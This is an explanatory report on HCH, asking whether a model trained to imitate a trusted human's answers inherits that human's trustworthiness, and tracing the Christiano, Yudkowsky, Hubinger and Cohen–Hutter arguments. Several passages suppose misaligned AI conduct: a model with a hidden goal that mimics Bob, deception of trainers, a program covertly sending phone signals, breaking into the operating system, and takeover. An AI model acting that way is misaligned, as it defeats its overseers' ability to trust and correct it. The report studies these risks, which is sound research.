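# Does an accurate imitator of human answers inherit the trustworthiness of the human in HCH?

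## HCH, its human and the model that takes the human's place

HCH is an imagined system for answering questions. A human receives a question and may put smaller questions to copies of themselves, who may do the same. The letters stand for "Humans Consulting HCH", so the name contains itself, as the system does. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, use HCH to describe what one careful person could conclude with far more time and help than anyone has. They find it attractive because a person they have reason to trust takes every step.

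Nobody can build a large HCH out of people, so a working version has to replace the person with a model that has learned to predict the person's answers. This report is about whether the reasons for trusting the person still hold for a model that predicts the person well. Answering that requires a fairly exact description of both systems.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano published the definition of HCH in January 2016 and later reposted it on the forum LessWrong. *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018) describes a human, Hugh, who has access to a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had access to the machine. In effect, Hugh consults a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano called this the best way he had of specifying "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely, and added that it had plenty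 of problems.

One problem is that a definition that refers to itself may not determine what the machine does. In the comments on the post, Richard_Kennaway asked how the recursion ever ends, since if Hugh passes a question to the machine, the simulated Hugh will pass it on too. Vaniver agreed that passing questions on unchanged creates an endless chain in which no work gets done. But Hugh can instead answer the questions he can, split the ones he can't, and note on each piece how many times it has already been split. Another commenter, cousin_it, pointed out that several different machines might fit the definition, including one whose "universal answer" brainwashes anyone who reads it into giving the same answer. Christiano accepted the point for chains of questions that never end, and said that ruling out a bad solution would take real work.

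A limit on depth removes this difficulty. Write $H(q)$ for the human's answer to question $q$ without help, and $H(q; M)$ for the human's answer with a machine $M$ to consult. Then

$$\text{HCH}_0(q) = H(q), \qquad \text{HCH}_d(q) = H(q;\ \text{HCH}_{d-1}) \quad \text{for } d \geq 1.$$

At depth 0 the human answers alone. At depth 1 the human may consult copies who answer alone. At depth 2 those copies may also consult copies who answer alone, and so on. A person may answer the same question differently on different days, so $H(q)$ is strictly a probability distribution over answers, and each run of the system draws one answer from it.

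HCH can be limited in other ways. The research organisation Ought, which studied how far people can solve hard problems in small separate pieces, capped the total number of calls. In Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a human has 15 minutes for each short task, each call carries a budget for further calls, and HCH is the case where that budget is unlimited. The human and the thinking time can also vary, so HCH is a family of systems, one for each combination of person and time limit.

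### One question, eleven nodes

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sketches how a person might break down the question of which of two public transit designs, A or B, is better for a city. We'll assume the human has an HCH of depth 2.

The human at the top asks which design is more useful, which costs less in total, and what could go wrong with each. A separate copy of the human takes each subquestion and sees only that one. The copy working on usefulness asks three more: which riders and routes each design serves badly, how many people would use it, and how speeds and delays compare. The copy working on cost asks four, about construction, maintenance, the effect on the city's landscape and daily life, and how to weigh money spent now against money spent later. The copy working on risks answers without asking any subquestions.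 The seven copies at the bottom have nobody to consult, so they answer from what they know.

The copies then pass their answers back up. Suppose the cost copy learns that A is cheaper to build and B cheaper to maintain, combines these answers, and reports that A costs slightly less overall. The usefulness copy reports that B serves the outer districts much better. The risk copy reports that B needs a tunnel, and that tunnels run late. The human at the top reads these three replies, sees none of the seven replies beneath them, and picks B, judging that serving the outer districts better is worth the extra money and the delay.

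Another person could read the same three replies and pick A. Christiano and colleagues stress that combining subanswers takes value judgments about which benefits count and which risks are acceptable. The copy at the leaf that weighs present against future spending has to make a value judgment too, so it matters a great deal whose copies fill the tree.

A node is one copy dealing with one question, and this tree has eleven. A leaf is a node that answers without asking anything further. Eight of the nodes are leaves: the seven at the bottom and the copy working on risks, who could have asked further questions but chose not to.

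### Why people cannot fill a large tree

A real tree grows quickly. If every node above the bottom asks three subquestions and the depth is 5, the tree has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364 nodes, of which 243 are leaves. At 15 minutes a node that comes to 91 hours of work for one answer, which a rich institution might pay for now and then. But the trees that alignment researchers have in mind are larger. In the comments on Christiano's post, cousin_it proposed ten levels, with ten queries from each person to the next level and a day of thinking for everyone. That makes about 1.1 billion nodes, or some three million years of labour. Christiano guessed that such a tree could get roughly from no calculus to general relativity, at least if its members could also pass around pointers to large pieces of data, and conceded that most people were less hopeful. (cousin_it replied that one day is too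 short even to get fluent in calculus.)

Small trees are slow as well. Ought (2018) ran seven one-hour online sessions in which seven to ten people split up reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test, mostly with 90 seconds for each contribution. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took the group at least one to two hours. The participants finished only a few of the problems they attempted. Ought began to bring in "oracles", people with full information who answered the less interesting subquestions directly so that the group could make progress on the rest of the tree. Ought regarded these sessions as practice in running such experiments and drew no firm conclusion about whether splitting works.

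*A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* explains that in the ideal system, time freezes for a node while its subquestions are being answered, so every reply seems to arrive immediately. A real person can't be frozen, so an experiment has to handle the wait some other way. If the clock keeps running, the whole tree has to finish within the top person's 15 minutes. If the clock stops, that person keeps thinking while waiting and gets more time than the rules allow. Ought preferred to have a new worker take over the notes whenever a reply comes in, although this loses whatever the previous worker had in mind and didn't write down.

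HCH has the same person at every node, fresh each time and with no memory of the other nodes. A team of workers would instead be many different people, and one person working through all 364 nodes in turn would remember the earlier ones and get tired. Ought (2020) had participants judge arguments split into trees of claims. Without any splitting, they did no better than chance at telling true main claims from false ones, and with one or two levels of splitting they did better. But their judgments varied so much from person to person that the results were brittle.

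### How a model learns to answer like someone

A model avoids these problems because it answers in seconds, many instances can run side by side, and each call can start from the same state. It must be trained to answer as the person would, and the standard method is imitation learning, also known as behavioral cloning.

It starts from a record: questions $q_1, \dots, q_N$ and the answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$ that the person gave. The model, with adjustable numbers $\theta$ inside it, takes a question and assigns a probability to every possible answer. Training changes $\theta$ so as to lower the prediction loss

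$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P_\theta(a_i \mid q_i).$$

The loss is small when the model gave high probability to what the person in fact said. An answer the model gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and an answer it gave probability 0.01 adds about 4.6, so confident misses raise the loss sharply. Language models predict each fragment of a word from the question and the fragments before it, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the fragments' probabilities.

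Suppose the person, asked to choose between designs A and B on many separate days, would choose B seven times in ten. A model gets the lowest average loss by giving B a probability of exactly 0.7. A model that gives B 0.9 does worse, although it favours the same design. A program gets an answer from the model by sampling, or drawing one answer at random according to the model's probabilities. Over many runs, answers sampled from a perfect predictor are indistinguishable from the person's. If the program always took the most likely answer, it would output B every time, unlike the person.

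The loss measures only how closely the model matches the recorded human answers, not whether they are true or wise, so a perfect imitator of a careless person is careless. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a scoring rule or a second model grades the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, whether or not any person would have given them.

### Predicting one step or predicting the whole tree

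Christiano insisted on distinguishing two ways to apply such a predictor to HCH. The first is HCHᴾ, which he defined, for a prediction algorithm P, as P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ. The second is to have P predict the output of HCH directly.

With the direct method, P takes the transit question and outputs what the whole tree would have concluded, without producing any subquestions. The natural training examples would be the results of finished HCH trees, but nobody has any for trees of the size that matters.

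In HCHᴾ, P reads the transit question and predicts the human's next move, such as asking the subquestion about usefulness. A program passes that subquestion to a new call of P, which may trigger further calls. P then predicts what the human would do after reading the reply. Each prediction covers one step by one person, and people can record such steps. Christiano expected HCHᴾ to be the worse of the two at predicting HCH but the easier to build. He also thought it would probably be less capable than P itself.

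Only HCHᴾ puts an imitator at each node. The human it imitates consults a machine that makes mistakes, unlike Hugh, whose machine is perfect. A faithful imitator therefore has to predict how that person would react to a garbled or mistaken reply, including whether they would notice.

Iterated amplification, a training scheme, is another way to approach HCH. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, writes Amp(M) for a human who answers questions with access to a model M. Training makes M imitate Amp(M); the human then works with the improved M, and the cycle repeats. With unlimited data, an unlimited model and unlimited training time, M would answer as HCH does. In practice M gives in a single pass the answer a person with helpers would have given, and the tree is no longer visible. Christiano and colleagues likewise say that what the model learns in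 their version will generally not mirror the way the human split the questions.

### Replacing the leaves, or everyone

Substitution, which means putting the imitator in the human's place, can be partial. If models take over only the 243 leaves of the 364-node tree, people fill the other 121 nodes, which takes about 30 hours of work instead of 91. A person then reads every answer that a model writes, and can find it odd, ask again in other words, or ignore it. The imitator's job is also fairly simple, since it answers small questions and never has to split one.

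In cousin_it's tree, the leaves make up nine tenths of the nodes, but replacing them all with a model still leaves 111 million days of human work. Large trees are practical only with a model at every node, or nearly every node. The model must then choose the subquestions as well as answer them, and the answers it gets back were written by other calls to the same model. A person sees only the top question and the final answer unless someone inspects the tree.

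*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), an OpenAI paper on summarizing whole novels, uses both arrangements. A fixed procedure cut each book into chunks. Each leaf node summarized a chunk of the original text, and each higher node summarized a string of summaries from below. To collect training data for a higher node, the team showed human labelers lower summaries that a model had written, because filling those nodes with people would have been "prohibitively expensive". After training, a single model filled every node for a new book, in trees up to three levels deep, and about 5% of its book summaries matched the quality of human-written ones. Because the cutting was automatic, the model never had to learn how to split a task, which a full imitator in HCH would have to do.

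Even earlier, in 2018 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, a model took the human's place at the nodes that split questions. An expert H first answered questions with help from a model X, and the researchers stored transcripts containing each question, its subquestions with X's replies, and the final answer. They trained a second model, H′, on these transcripts to predict H's decisions. H′ then replaced H in producing most of X's training data, with the stated aim of reducing the burden on the human expert. H kept supplying some new transcripts throughout, because X kept changing and H′ had to learn how H would respond to its new replies.

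Across five tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a network, the method needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to H, whereas ordinary training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. But H was a short algorithm that split each problem in a fixed way, not a person, and the researchers said their results gave no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real problems. H′ therefore imitated something far simpler than the human in HCH. Hubinger later described a looser mixture for real training, in which the model takes the human's place some fixed share of the time, or more often when it is confident.

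Programs with this recursive structure are now in ordinary use, with no person inside. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let a language model write code that calls language models on pieces of a long text, up to three levels down. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) also uses one model to solve both the main problem and every subproblem. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model for this purpose on 1,000 selected runs of a larger model, so it imitates another machine. The language models in such programs have usually also been trained with reinforcement learning, as the book summarizer was, and that training moves them away from purely predicting what any person would say.

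## The argument that an accurate imitator is as trustworthy as the human

Suppose training could produce a model that predicts one person's answers very well. Whether the model can replace that person depends on what people trusted the person to do.

### What people trust the human to do

HCH's designers would pick someone who means well, in the sense of wanting their answers to leave the people asking better off. In the transit example, such a person wouldn't let a cousin's land in the outer districts lead them to favour design B. The post *universality and security amplification* describes a cooperative agent as one that is honest, volunteers helpful information and follows instructions in conversation. Anyone can check a transcript for these behaviours, but not for the good intentions behind them. Those are a fact about the person, and a patient swindler who lacked them could produce the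 same transcript for years.

The human also has to refrain from dangerous searches. A node with a computer could answer the transit question by having a program try millions of texts and keep whichever one a reader finds most convincing. That text would be persuasive whether or not it was true. Hubinger's case for trusting HCH rests partly on telling the humans not to run arbitrary programs like this. If a node orders such a search, the order appears among its moves, so its answers mostly show whether it follows the rule. But a search could also happen inside the node, between reading a question and writing the reply. This isn't a concern with a person, because nobody can go through millions of texts in their head in 15 minutes. A model doesn't acquire that limit by learning the person's answers.

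Some questions will be strange or manipulative. A subquestion might contain a threat, or a suspiciously persuasive argument for dropping every other concern. HCH needs a human who notices this and refuses. A model can learn to refuse from examples, because a refusal is an answer. But the human can refuse a trick unlike any earlier one because they notice the manipulation, which is a fact about the person and not part of the answer.

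People also expect the human to answer sensibly in cases nobody foresaw, and a tree with a billion nodes will include many such cases. This expectation is about answers, but nobody has collected those answers yet, so the only grounds for it are what we know of the person, for instance that they are humane and tend to admit when a question is beyond them.

### The argument and its logic

The case for substitution is short:

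1. The human tree is safe.
2. The tree's output depends on a node only through that node's answers. (The subquestions a node asks count as answers here.)
3. The imitator gives the human's answers.
4. So the imitated tree is safe.

The logic holds if "the human's answers" means the same answers with the same probabilities, for every question and every set of replies a node could receive. Let $P$ be the imitator and $\text{HCH}^P_d$ the imitated tree of depth $d$. At depth 0 a single node answers alone, so the human tree and the imitated tree give each answer with equal probability. At depth 1, the top node asks its first subquestion with the same probabilities in both trees, gets back replies with the same probabilities, and reacts to them in the same way, so the final answers match as well. The same reasoning extends the match from depth 1 to depth 2, and so on:

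$$\text{HCH}^P_d(q) = \text{HCH}_d(q) \quad \text{for every question } q \text{ and every depth } d.$$

The equation assumes that separate calls to the model are independent of each other, as fresh copies of a person would be.

Anyone who doubts the conclusion therefore has to doubt a premise or ask what "safe" means. If safety depends only on what the tree outputs, trees with equal outputs are equally safe. A critic of Hubinger's version of the argument pointed out that safety may depend on more than that. One model might give perfect answers, while another first breaks into the computer's operating system and then gives the same answers. Training on answers would not favor one over the other. Hubinger replied that every channel through which a model can affect the world should count as part of its output. This preserves the argument but makes the third premise harder to satisfy, because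 the imitator now has to match the human in what it does to the hardware, and a record of questions and answers contains no information about that.

### From the pseudo-genie to Bob

Christiano was defending a version of this argument by 2015, in an exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment. They were discussing "genies", AI systems that carry out orders and consult a human along the way. Christiano proposed turning a safe genie into a "pseudo-genie". Whenever the original would consult the human, the pseudo-genie does so only with a small probability. The rest of the time it predicts what the human would say and carries on as if the human had said it. Christiano's weak claim is that the pseudo-genie fails catastrophically only if it makes an inaccurate prediction or the real genie would have failed catastrophically too. His strong claim adds that, if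 the human behaves sensibly, the inaccurate prediction must be obviously and badly wrong.

Yudkowsky (2015) accepted the weak claim on two conditions. Missing the last 99 simulated conversations must not change how the human behaves, and the genie must predict people reliably at the moments that matter most. HCH meets the first condition by design, since each copy starts fresh. Yudkowsky expected most genies worth building to fail the second.

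He also doubted that a disastrous error would be obvious to the AI. For example, suppose a human can look into ten barrels and an AI can't. The first nine hold red balls, and the human says "red" each time. The tenth holds white balls, but the AI predicts "red". The human is appalled, although "red" was a reasonable guess from the nine earlier answers. Yudkowsky wanted to keep real humans involved because an error can appal a person even when a good modeller could not have known it was wrong.

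Christiano was confident because he thought ordinary prediction errors would be regrettable but not catastrophic. A model that mispredicts someone will do things that person didn't quite want, but in his view a catastrophe requires a model that competently pursues some alien goal. He didn't expect a pseudo-genie to predict that he would give orders that foreseeably led to his own death, because a model doesn't need a subtle understanding of human values to know that he wouldn't. Yudkowsky disagreed, partly because the human could die even if the machine predicted correctly. A powerful search might find a proposal that the human would approve by mistake, and the machine would predict that approval. In HCH, that would be a failure of the human tree, which the imitated tree would reproduce.

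By 2018 Yudkowsky had criticized Christiano's wider plan in detail, but he conceded that an exact imitation of a human would have the same alignment properties as the human. He named Christiano as someone he would give "the keys to the universe", expecting to get them back.

Yudkowsky explained the concession by comparing imitation with reinforcement learning. Suppose a team rewards a model for writing a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. They can test whether the program solves cubes, but it's much harder to test whether it does only that. In Yudkowsky's example, the program also manipulates the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals, and the reward is the same whether or not it does this. He called this the X-and-only-X problem. An exact imitator of a human programmer would give the program exactly the features the human would have given it, so exact imitation would bypass the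 problem entirely. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation would do this.

In the comments on *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (Hubinger, posting as evhub, 2021), johnswentworth put the argument more cautiously. An AI that imitates humans may not be perfectly safe, but it is at least as safe as the humans it imitates. If it imitates people who work on alignment, it is at least as likely as they are to solve the problem, and perhaps more likely, since simulated people may have more time. johnswentworth added two conditions: the system must do the kind of alignment research that the real people would do, and it must imitate them correctly.

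HCH doesn't meet the condition about the kind of work, because its humans work in short sessions and don't remember other sessions, which isn't how researchers normally work. johnswentworth expected HCH to do much worse than ordinary research on both safety and capability. The guarantee of "at least as safe as the humans" therefore covers a model of one person working normally. It extends to a tree of such models only if the human tree is safe, which is a separate claim.

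Another commenter in evhub's thread, Edouard Harris, gave the example of Bob, who is clever and wants the best for humanity. If we could copy Bob's brain into software and run it a million times faster, he would have a million years to think in every calendar year. We can't copy his brain, but we might train a model on his behaviour and speed that up. Harris thought the weak point was finding a good enough Bob. Yudkowsky answered that the copying would fail first, because nobody will have a high-fidelity Bob in time, and imperfect Bobs doing vast amounts of work would kill everyone. He added that sufficiently extreme demands would break even a faithfully simulated Bob, though he expected HCH to fail long before then.

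Hubinger, one of the argument's main defenders, agreed with Yudkowsky here and did not think a close match in observed answers was enough. He wrote that if the only guarantee about a model is that it behaves like Bob, it is clearly not safe to amplify and probably not safe even to train. It may have some goal of its own that happens to produce Bob-like behaviour. He hoped to build a model that really is trying to imitate.

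### What the training loss rewards at its best

Elsewhere Hubinger stated the argument in terms of the training loss. He called a loss function $L$ *outer aligned at optimum* if every model that does as well as possible on it is at least trying to do what we want. In symbols, with $\mathcal{M}$ the set of all possible models, the condition is that

$$\text{if } L(M^*) = \min_{M \in \mathcal{M}} L(M), \text{ then } M^* \text{ is trying to do what we want.}$$

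Hubinger chose the word "trying" in the definition so that HCH would still count as aligned when it makes honest mistakes.

He applied this to iterated amplification, where a model $M$ learns to imitate a human who is consulting $M$. At the lowest possible loss, $M(q) = H(q; M)$ for every $q$. This is Christiano's definition of HCH, provided that a depth limit or some other condition excludes other machines that might satisfy the equation. If HCH is trying to do what we want, imitative training passes the test.

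Hubinger argued that the same case can't be made for rival methods. Suppose training rewards a model for answers that a human approves of, with earlier versions of the model helping the human to judge. Perfect training then gives a tree in which humans alternate with models that maximize human approval. People often approve of flattering or misleading answers, so he didn't consider that tree safe. In debate, two models argue in front of a human judge, and nobody knows what perfect play looks like. With HCH, one can at least reason about what the people in the tree would do.

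No real training run reaches the optimum, but Hubinger argued that what happens there still matters because of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops tracking what people care about once they optimize hard for it. A loss that gives good results with today's models may give bad ones when stronger models lower it further. If the lowest point of the loss is known to be good, that danger goes away. Hubinger was explicit that other dangers remain before the optimum, where a model may be pursuing a proxy or deceiving the people who train it.

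His claim therefore describes the result of perfect training and leaves open how trustworthy a nearly perfect model is. Also, the loss in the definition measures the model's answers, but Hubinger wants a guarantee about what the model is trying to do.

### A claim about human extinction

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend a narrower conclusion with fewer technical assumptions. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would accept everyone's extinction. A model that seized control and let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human, so an advanced imitator, which imitates well, very likely won't do this. Training a model to be indistinguishable from humans pushes it towards a safe target, and Cohen and Hutter think anyone who predicts a disaster should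 explain carefully how that training would fail. They rebut six such explanations, most of which involve some part of the model hijacking its behaviour.

One reader objected that nobody has data on what a human would do if they could suddenly dominate everyone else, because no human has ever had the chance. The objection is stronger in HCH, where the person being imitated has thousands or billions of helpers. Someone who wouldn't do a thing with ordinary resources might do it with a trillion dollars.

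Avoiding extinction is also a much weaker requirement than deserving trust. A model could meet it and still give bad advice about tunnels, or give in to every threat that turned up in a subquestion. But Cohen and Hutter make a strong case that an imitator would meet this weaker requirement, because it doesn't have to imitate people perfectly and only has to avoid one very conspicuous kind of departure from how they behave.

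### Do good people make a good tree?

Yudkowsky objected to the premise that the human tree is safe, arguing that well-meaning parts don't necessarily make a well-meaning whole. He adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which a person in a room who speaks only English follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols. The room might converse in Chinese while the person inside understands none of it. Yudkowsky noted that if the room placed a restaurant order, the person couldn't make it reflect their own taste in food.

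Yudkowsky used the name "Chinese Room Bureaucracy" for a system Christiano had described to him, in which people each live for a single day and pass messages around, and nobody understands the whole. His test case was Hessian-free optimization, a technique for training neural networks that nobody can use properly without knowing calculus. If each copy started the day knowing arithmetic and could learn algebra by the evening, the copies in a huge tree that invented the technique would, he thought, in effect be running an intelligent program by hand without understanding it. Their freedom to write down something else whenever a step looked wrong wouldn't help, even if they were all decent people, because no copy could tell whether the calculation served a good end or a bad one. The copy in the transit tree that weighs present against future spending is in a mild version of this position, since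 it sees one subquestion and doesn't know what the answer is for.

Christiano replied that he had never argued that a system of aligned parts is aligned. In his view, systems become misaligned because of particular optimization pressures. His plan was to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimization internally, combine them in a way that adds ability without adding harmful optimization, and repeat. He accepted that aligned agents can together carry out unaligned optimization, and that the plan fails if they do.

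This argument is better than the one Yudkowsky attacked, but it depends mostly on the human refraining from dangerous searches, which is only one of the things people trust the human to do. Good intentions at every node aren't enough if one node starts a search whose results no node can judge. For example, Yudkowsky expected that if the tree came to work like a process that breeds ideas and keeps those its members approve of most, it would find ways of hacking the members, since people "are not secure systems".

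Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether a tree of humans could reach good answers without an outside score. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, improved by repeatedly learning from its own searches, and the rules of the game determined who had won. A tree of humans has no such score, so it can only reach answers that the humans' own judgment would lead them to if they kept thinking. Christiano agreed, but thought people would eventually converge on good enough answers, even if each had only a short time. Yudkowsky was fairly comfortable with a civilization of long-lived copies of Christiano, but had doubts about copies who last a day.

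Christiano traced the dispute to whether people can split hard thinking into pieces they each understand. He wanted experiments to settle it, but Ought's early sessions did not.

Hubinger defended the human tree by arguing that HCH is "just a bunch of humans", and that careful instructions can keep them from the dangerous moves. Critics answered that human society is also a bunch of humans, and often does things that no intelligent person would have decided on alone. Another critic objected that if everyone in the tree were told to answer only simple arithmetic questions, HCH would be safe but useless. Hubinger agreed, and restated his view as a bet that careful instructions are more likely to leave HCH too weak than to leave it unaligned. On that reading, the first premise is plausible for some version of HCH, but nobody knows how capable that version is.

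### An exact copy has the human's faults

An exact imitator also inherits the person's flaws. Christiano himself pointed out that an input that makes a human behave badly will make a competent imitator of that human behave badly too. He considered a phrase that derails anyone who reads it, an argument that convinces people although it shouldn't, and a thought experiment so upsetting that people answer it irrationally. A person encounters few such inputs in a lifetime, and if one does affect them, friends and colleagues may notice. An HCH tree can receive them much more often, and every node has the same weaknesses.

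Christiano hoped that the tree could protect its members from attacks. *Universality and security amplification* defines an attack as a sequence of messages that makes an agent stop behaving cooperatively. It suggests that a large group might break a complex query into smaller pieces until each is too simple to contain an attack. If that works, the human tree is more secure than the human alone. An exact imitator would inherit this extra security along with the weaknesses, because it would split the query the same way.

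An accurate imitator also inherits dishonesty. In Hubinger's thread, the commenter dxu asked why an imitator wouldn't deceive people if the process it imitates would. Hubinger replied that of course it would, and that the solution is to avoid imitating anything deceptive.

However, good people sometimes mislead others for good reasons. One alignment researcher described a contrived case in which a human is asked "What is the capital of France?" and knows that writing "42" will save the world and that any other output will doom it. A good person would write "42", and so would an exact imitation of a good person. A machine that always answered the question asked would have to depart from the human in such cases. The argument for imitation would not cover its behaviour there, so its safety would have to be shown some other way.

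### Three ways to be inexact

No trained model will match a person exactly, so the premise that the imitator gives the human's answers can only be approximately true. Yudkowsky asked how quickly safety declines as the match gets worse. He answered that it depends on what "close" means, and he considered three possible meanings.

A model might be close in the sense that its outputs differ only slightly from the human's. Yudkowsky's example was Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two outputs written as lists of numbers. He expected the protection to disappear very quickly on this measure if something clever were choosing the differences. A program of ten thousand lines might match the human's in all but one, and that line may be the one that sends the phone signals. A random change to the line would probably just make the program crash, so how bad a small difference can be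 depends a great deal on what produced it.

The prediction loss also measures closeness between outputs, and we can't tell from a low average loss whether the remaining differences are spelling mistakes or something worse.

Yudkowsky thought a copy that behaves exactly like Paul Christiano "but 5 IQ points dumber" would be pretty safe. It would miss things the real Christiano would catch and split some questions badly, but it wouldn't hide a phone transmitter in a Rubik's Cube program, because a slightly duller Christiano wouldn't want to. Yudkowsky's condition was that the imitation must be inexact in precisely this way and no other, and that we must know this for sure. That condition is hard to meet, because ordinary training doesn't assure us that the model's errors are those a slightly duller Christiano would make.

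The last was a model that passes a Turing test, in which a human judge exchanges messages with it and can't tell it from a person. Here, Yudkowsky thought, the protection vanishes entirely. The test rules out only what a judge can detect, and plenty of lethal things are beyond that. (He also argued that a machine able to pass a strong version of the test would probably be smarter than the people in it.)

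Cohen and Hutter say that a model that took over the world would be easy to tell from a human, which can look like an appeal to the same test. But that difference would be obvious only after the takeover, and training compares answers at the time the model gives them. An answer that leads to disaster years later may look quite ordinary then. Cohen and Hutter can reply that nothing in imitative training selects for such answers, and that a model making random mistakes is very unlikely to produce a plan for taking over the world. Christiano's view that mispredictions tend to be harmless relies on much the same idea. The reply is good if errors are random, but Yudkowsky was worried about errors chosen by something inside the model.

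### Why Christiano didn't rely on exact imitation

Christiano did not rely on the third premise in its exact form. When Yudkowsky credited him with the idea of escaping the X-and-only-X problem through perfect imitation, Christiano replied that he didn't think perfect imitation was plausible and hoped to solve the problem another way. A reader called Eli, summarizing the exchange, described a dilemma. Very exact imitations require enormous computing power and an AI that is already superintelligent. Inexact ones are either not very intelligent or may be doing unsafe things alongside the imitation. On Eli's reading, Christiano chose inexact imitations and planned to make them safe with outside checks, which depend on a smarter overseer that people can trust.

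Christiano described two such checks. In the first, "informed oversight", an overseer that is smarter than the model and can see some of its thinking looks for harmful side effects that the model's actions were chosen to produce. The second is to search for situations in which the model is especially likely to behave badly, to prove that it won't behave badly, or to understand its internals well enough to see why it won't. He called both problems hard, and said he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed if someone showed him that either was impossible.

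With these checks in place, he was willing to use imitators that "mess up all over the place". This in effect replaces the third premise, that the imitator gives the human's answers, with the premise that it departs from them only through honest incompetence and never because it is optimizing for something else. The conclusion becomes that the imitated tree may be much less capable than the human tree but has to be no more malicious. People could in principle test the original premise by comparing the imitator's answers with the human's. That comparison is not enough to test the new premise, which is about why the answers differ.

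Christiano and Ought later moved from imitation to training on human approval, which Hubinger considered less safe. According to a researcher who had discussed the change with them, one reason was that as the human gets more help from the tree, the answers become too sophisticated for the model to reproduce. A model trained to come as close as it can may then do badly, unless someone finds a better definition of "close". Similarly, a student who tries to copy a proof without being able to follow it may get most of the symbols right but still end up with an invalid proof.

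Yudkowsky's conditions for taking the plan seriously allowed the imitations to be imperfect. He wrote $D$ for the degree of imperfection a system allows, and called a copy with that much imperfection a $D$-imitation. A new model trained to imitate a whole group of $D$-imitations, with the same tolerance, is a $DD$-imitation. He said he would start to take a practical interest if he believed several things at once, including that $D$-imitations and $DD$-imitations both robustly preserve the goodness of the original people.

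## How small errors of imitation add up across the tree

An imitator that answers differently from the human on one question in a thousand would pass for that person in almost any conversation. But a tree of 364 nodes gives it 364 chances to differ, and one odd answer near the bottom can change every answer above it. Yudkowsky required that imperfect imitations preserve the goodness of the original. Whether they do depends partly on the size of the tree, because the more nodes it has, the less error each can have.

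### Running the two trees side by side

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the human picks design B 70% of the time and the imitator picks it 75% of the time, the distance is 0.05. This distance is also the smallest chance of disagreement we can get by linking their random choices. Suppose we draw one random number between 0 and 1, and the human picks B if it is below 0.70 while the imitator picks B if it is below 0.75. They disagree only when the number falls between 0.70 and 0.75, which happens 5% of the time.

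Now run the human tree and the imitated tree on the same question, linking the choices at every node in this way, and stop at the first disagreement. Until then, every node has received the same question and the same replies in both trees. So the chance that the first disagreement comes at a particular node is at most the imitator's average distance from the human on the questions that reach that node in the human tree. If no node disagrees, the final answers are the same. Adding up the nodes gives

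$$D_{\text{TV}}(\text{human tree},\ \text{imitated tree}) \;\leq\; \sum_{v \in S} \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(x_v)\big].$$

Here $S$ is the set of nodes where the imitator replaces the human, $x_v$ is what node $v$ receives in the human tree, and $\delta(x)$ is the distance between human and imitator when both receive $x$. A node that asks subquestions makes several moves, and $\delta$ has to cover all of them. The imitator's behavior after it first departs from the human doesn't matter, because the bound already counts that run as a failure. But $\delta$ has to be small on the questions in the human tree, which may not resemble the training questions.

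As in the exact case, the argument assumes that nodes share no memory. Suppose a node asks two others to toss a coin and report the result. Two copies of the human would agree half the time, but two calls to a model that start from the same random seed would always agree, even though each call on its own is at distance zero from the human.

If the imitator fills all 364 nodes at a distance of 0.001 each, the bound is 0.364. If the nodes disagree independently, the chance of at least one disagreement is a little lower, about 0.305. If the imitator fills only the 243 leaves, the bound is 0.243. A tree with ten subquestions per node and depth 6 has 1,111,111 nodes, so a bound near 1% requires a distance of about 0.00000001 per node. No one could realistically run enough test questions to confirm a distance that small.

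### Counting only harmful answers

These figures describe the worst case, in which any disagreement ruins the result. Some tasks are like that. If a tree checks a long proof line by line, one node that accepts a false line can make the verdict wrong. But the bound also counts a disagreement as a complete failure when it doesn't affect the result. In the transit example, the copy working on risks might write that tunnels "usually" run late where the imitator writes "often", and the person at the top would pick B either way.

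We can instead count only harmful moves. A move is harmful if it could lead to a harmful final answer even when all the other moves are acceptable. Let $h(x)$ be the chance that the imitator makes a harmful move when it receives $x$. The chance of a harmful final answer is then at most the sum of the average $h(x_v)$ over the replaced nodes, plus the chance that any of the remaining humans makes a harmful move. If one departure in a thousand is harmful, the bound for the 364-node tree falls from 0.364 to 0.000364. The million-node tree still requires a rate of about one in a hundred million, but that requirement now applies only to harmful moves.

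The drawback is that harmless departures change which questions come next, so the $x_v$ in this sum come from the imitated tree. The imitator therefore has to avoid harm on questions that might never have come up in the human tree.

It also assumes that acceptable moves add up to an acceptable answer. Suppose the human would raise an important objection at one node in a hundred, and the objection only needs to be raised once. Across 100 nodes, the human tree would have a 63% chance of raising it at least once. An imitator that always gave its most likely answer would never raise it, even though it would look right 99% of the time at each node and no single omission would be harmful. Sampling avoids this failure, but a slight bias in the same direction at every node, such as optimism about tunnel costs, can build up in the same way.

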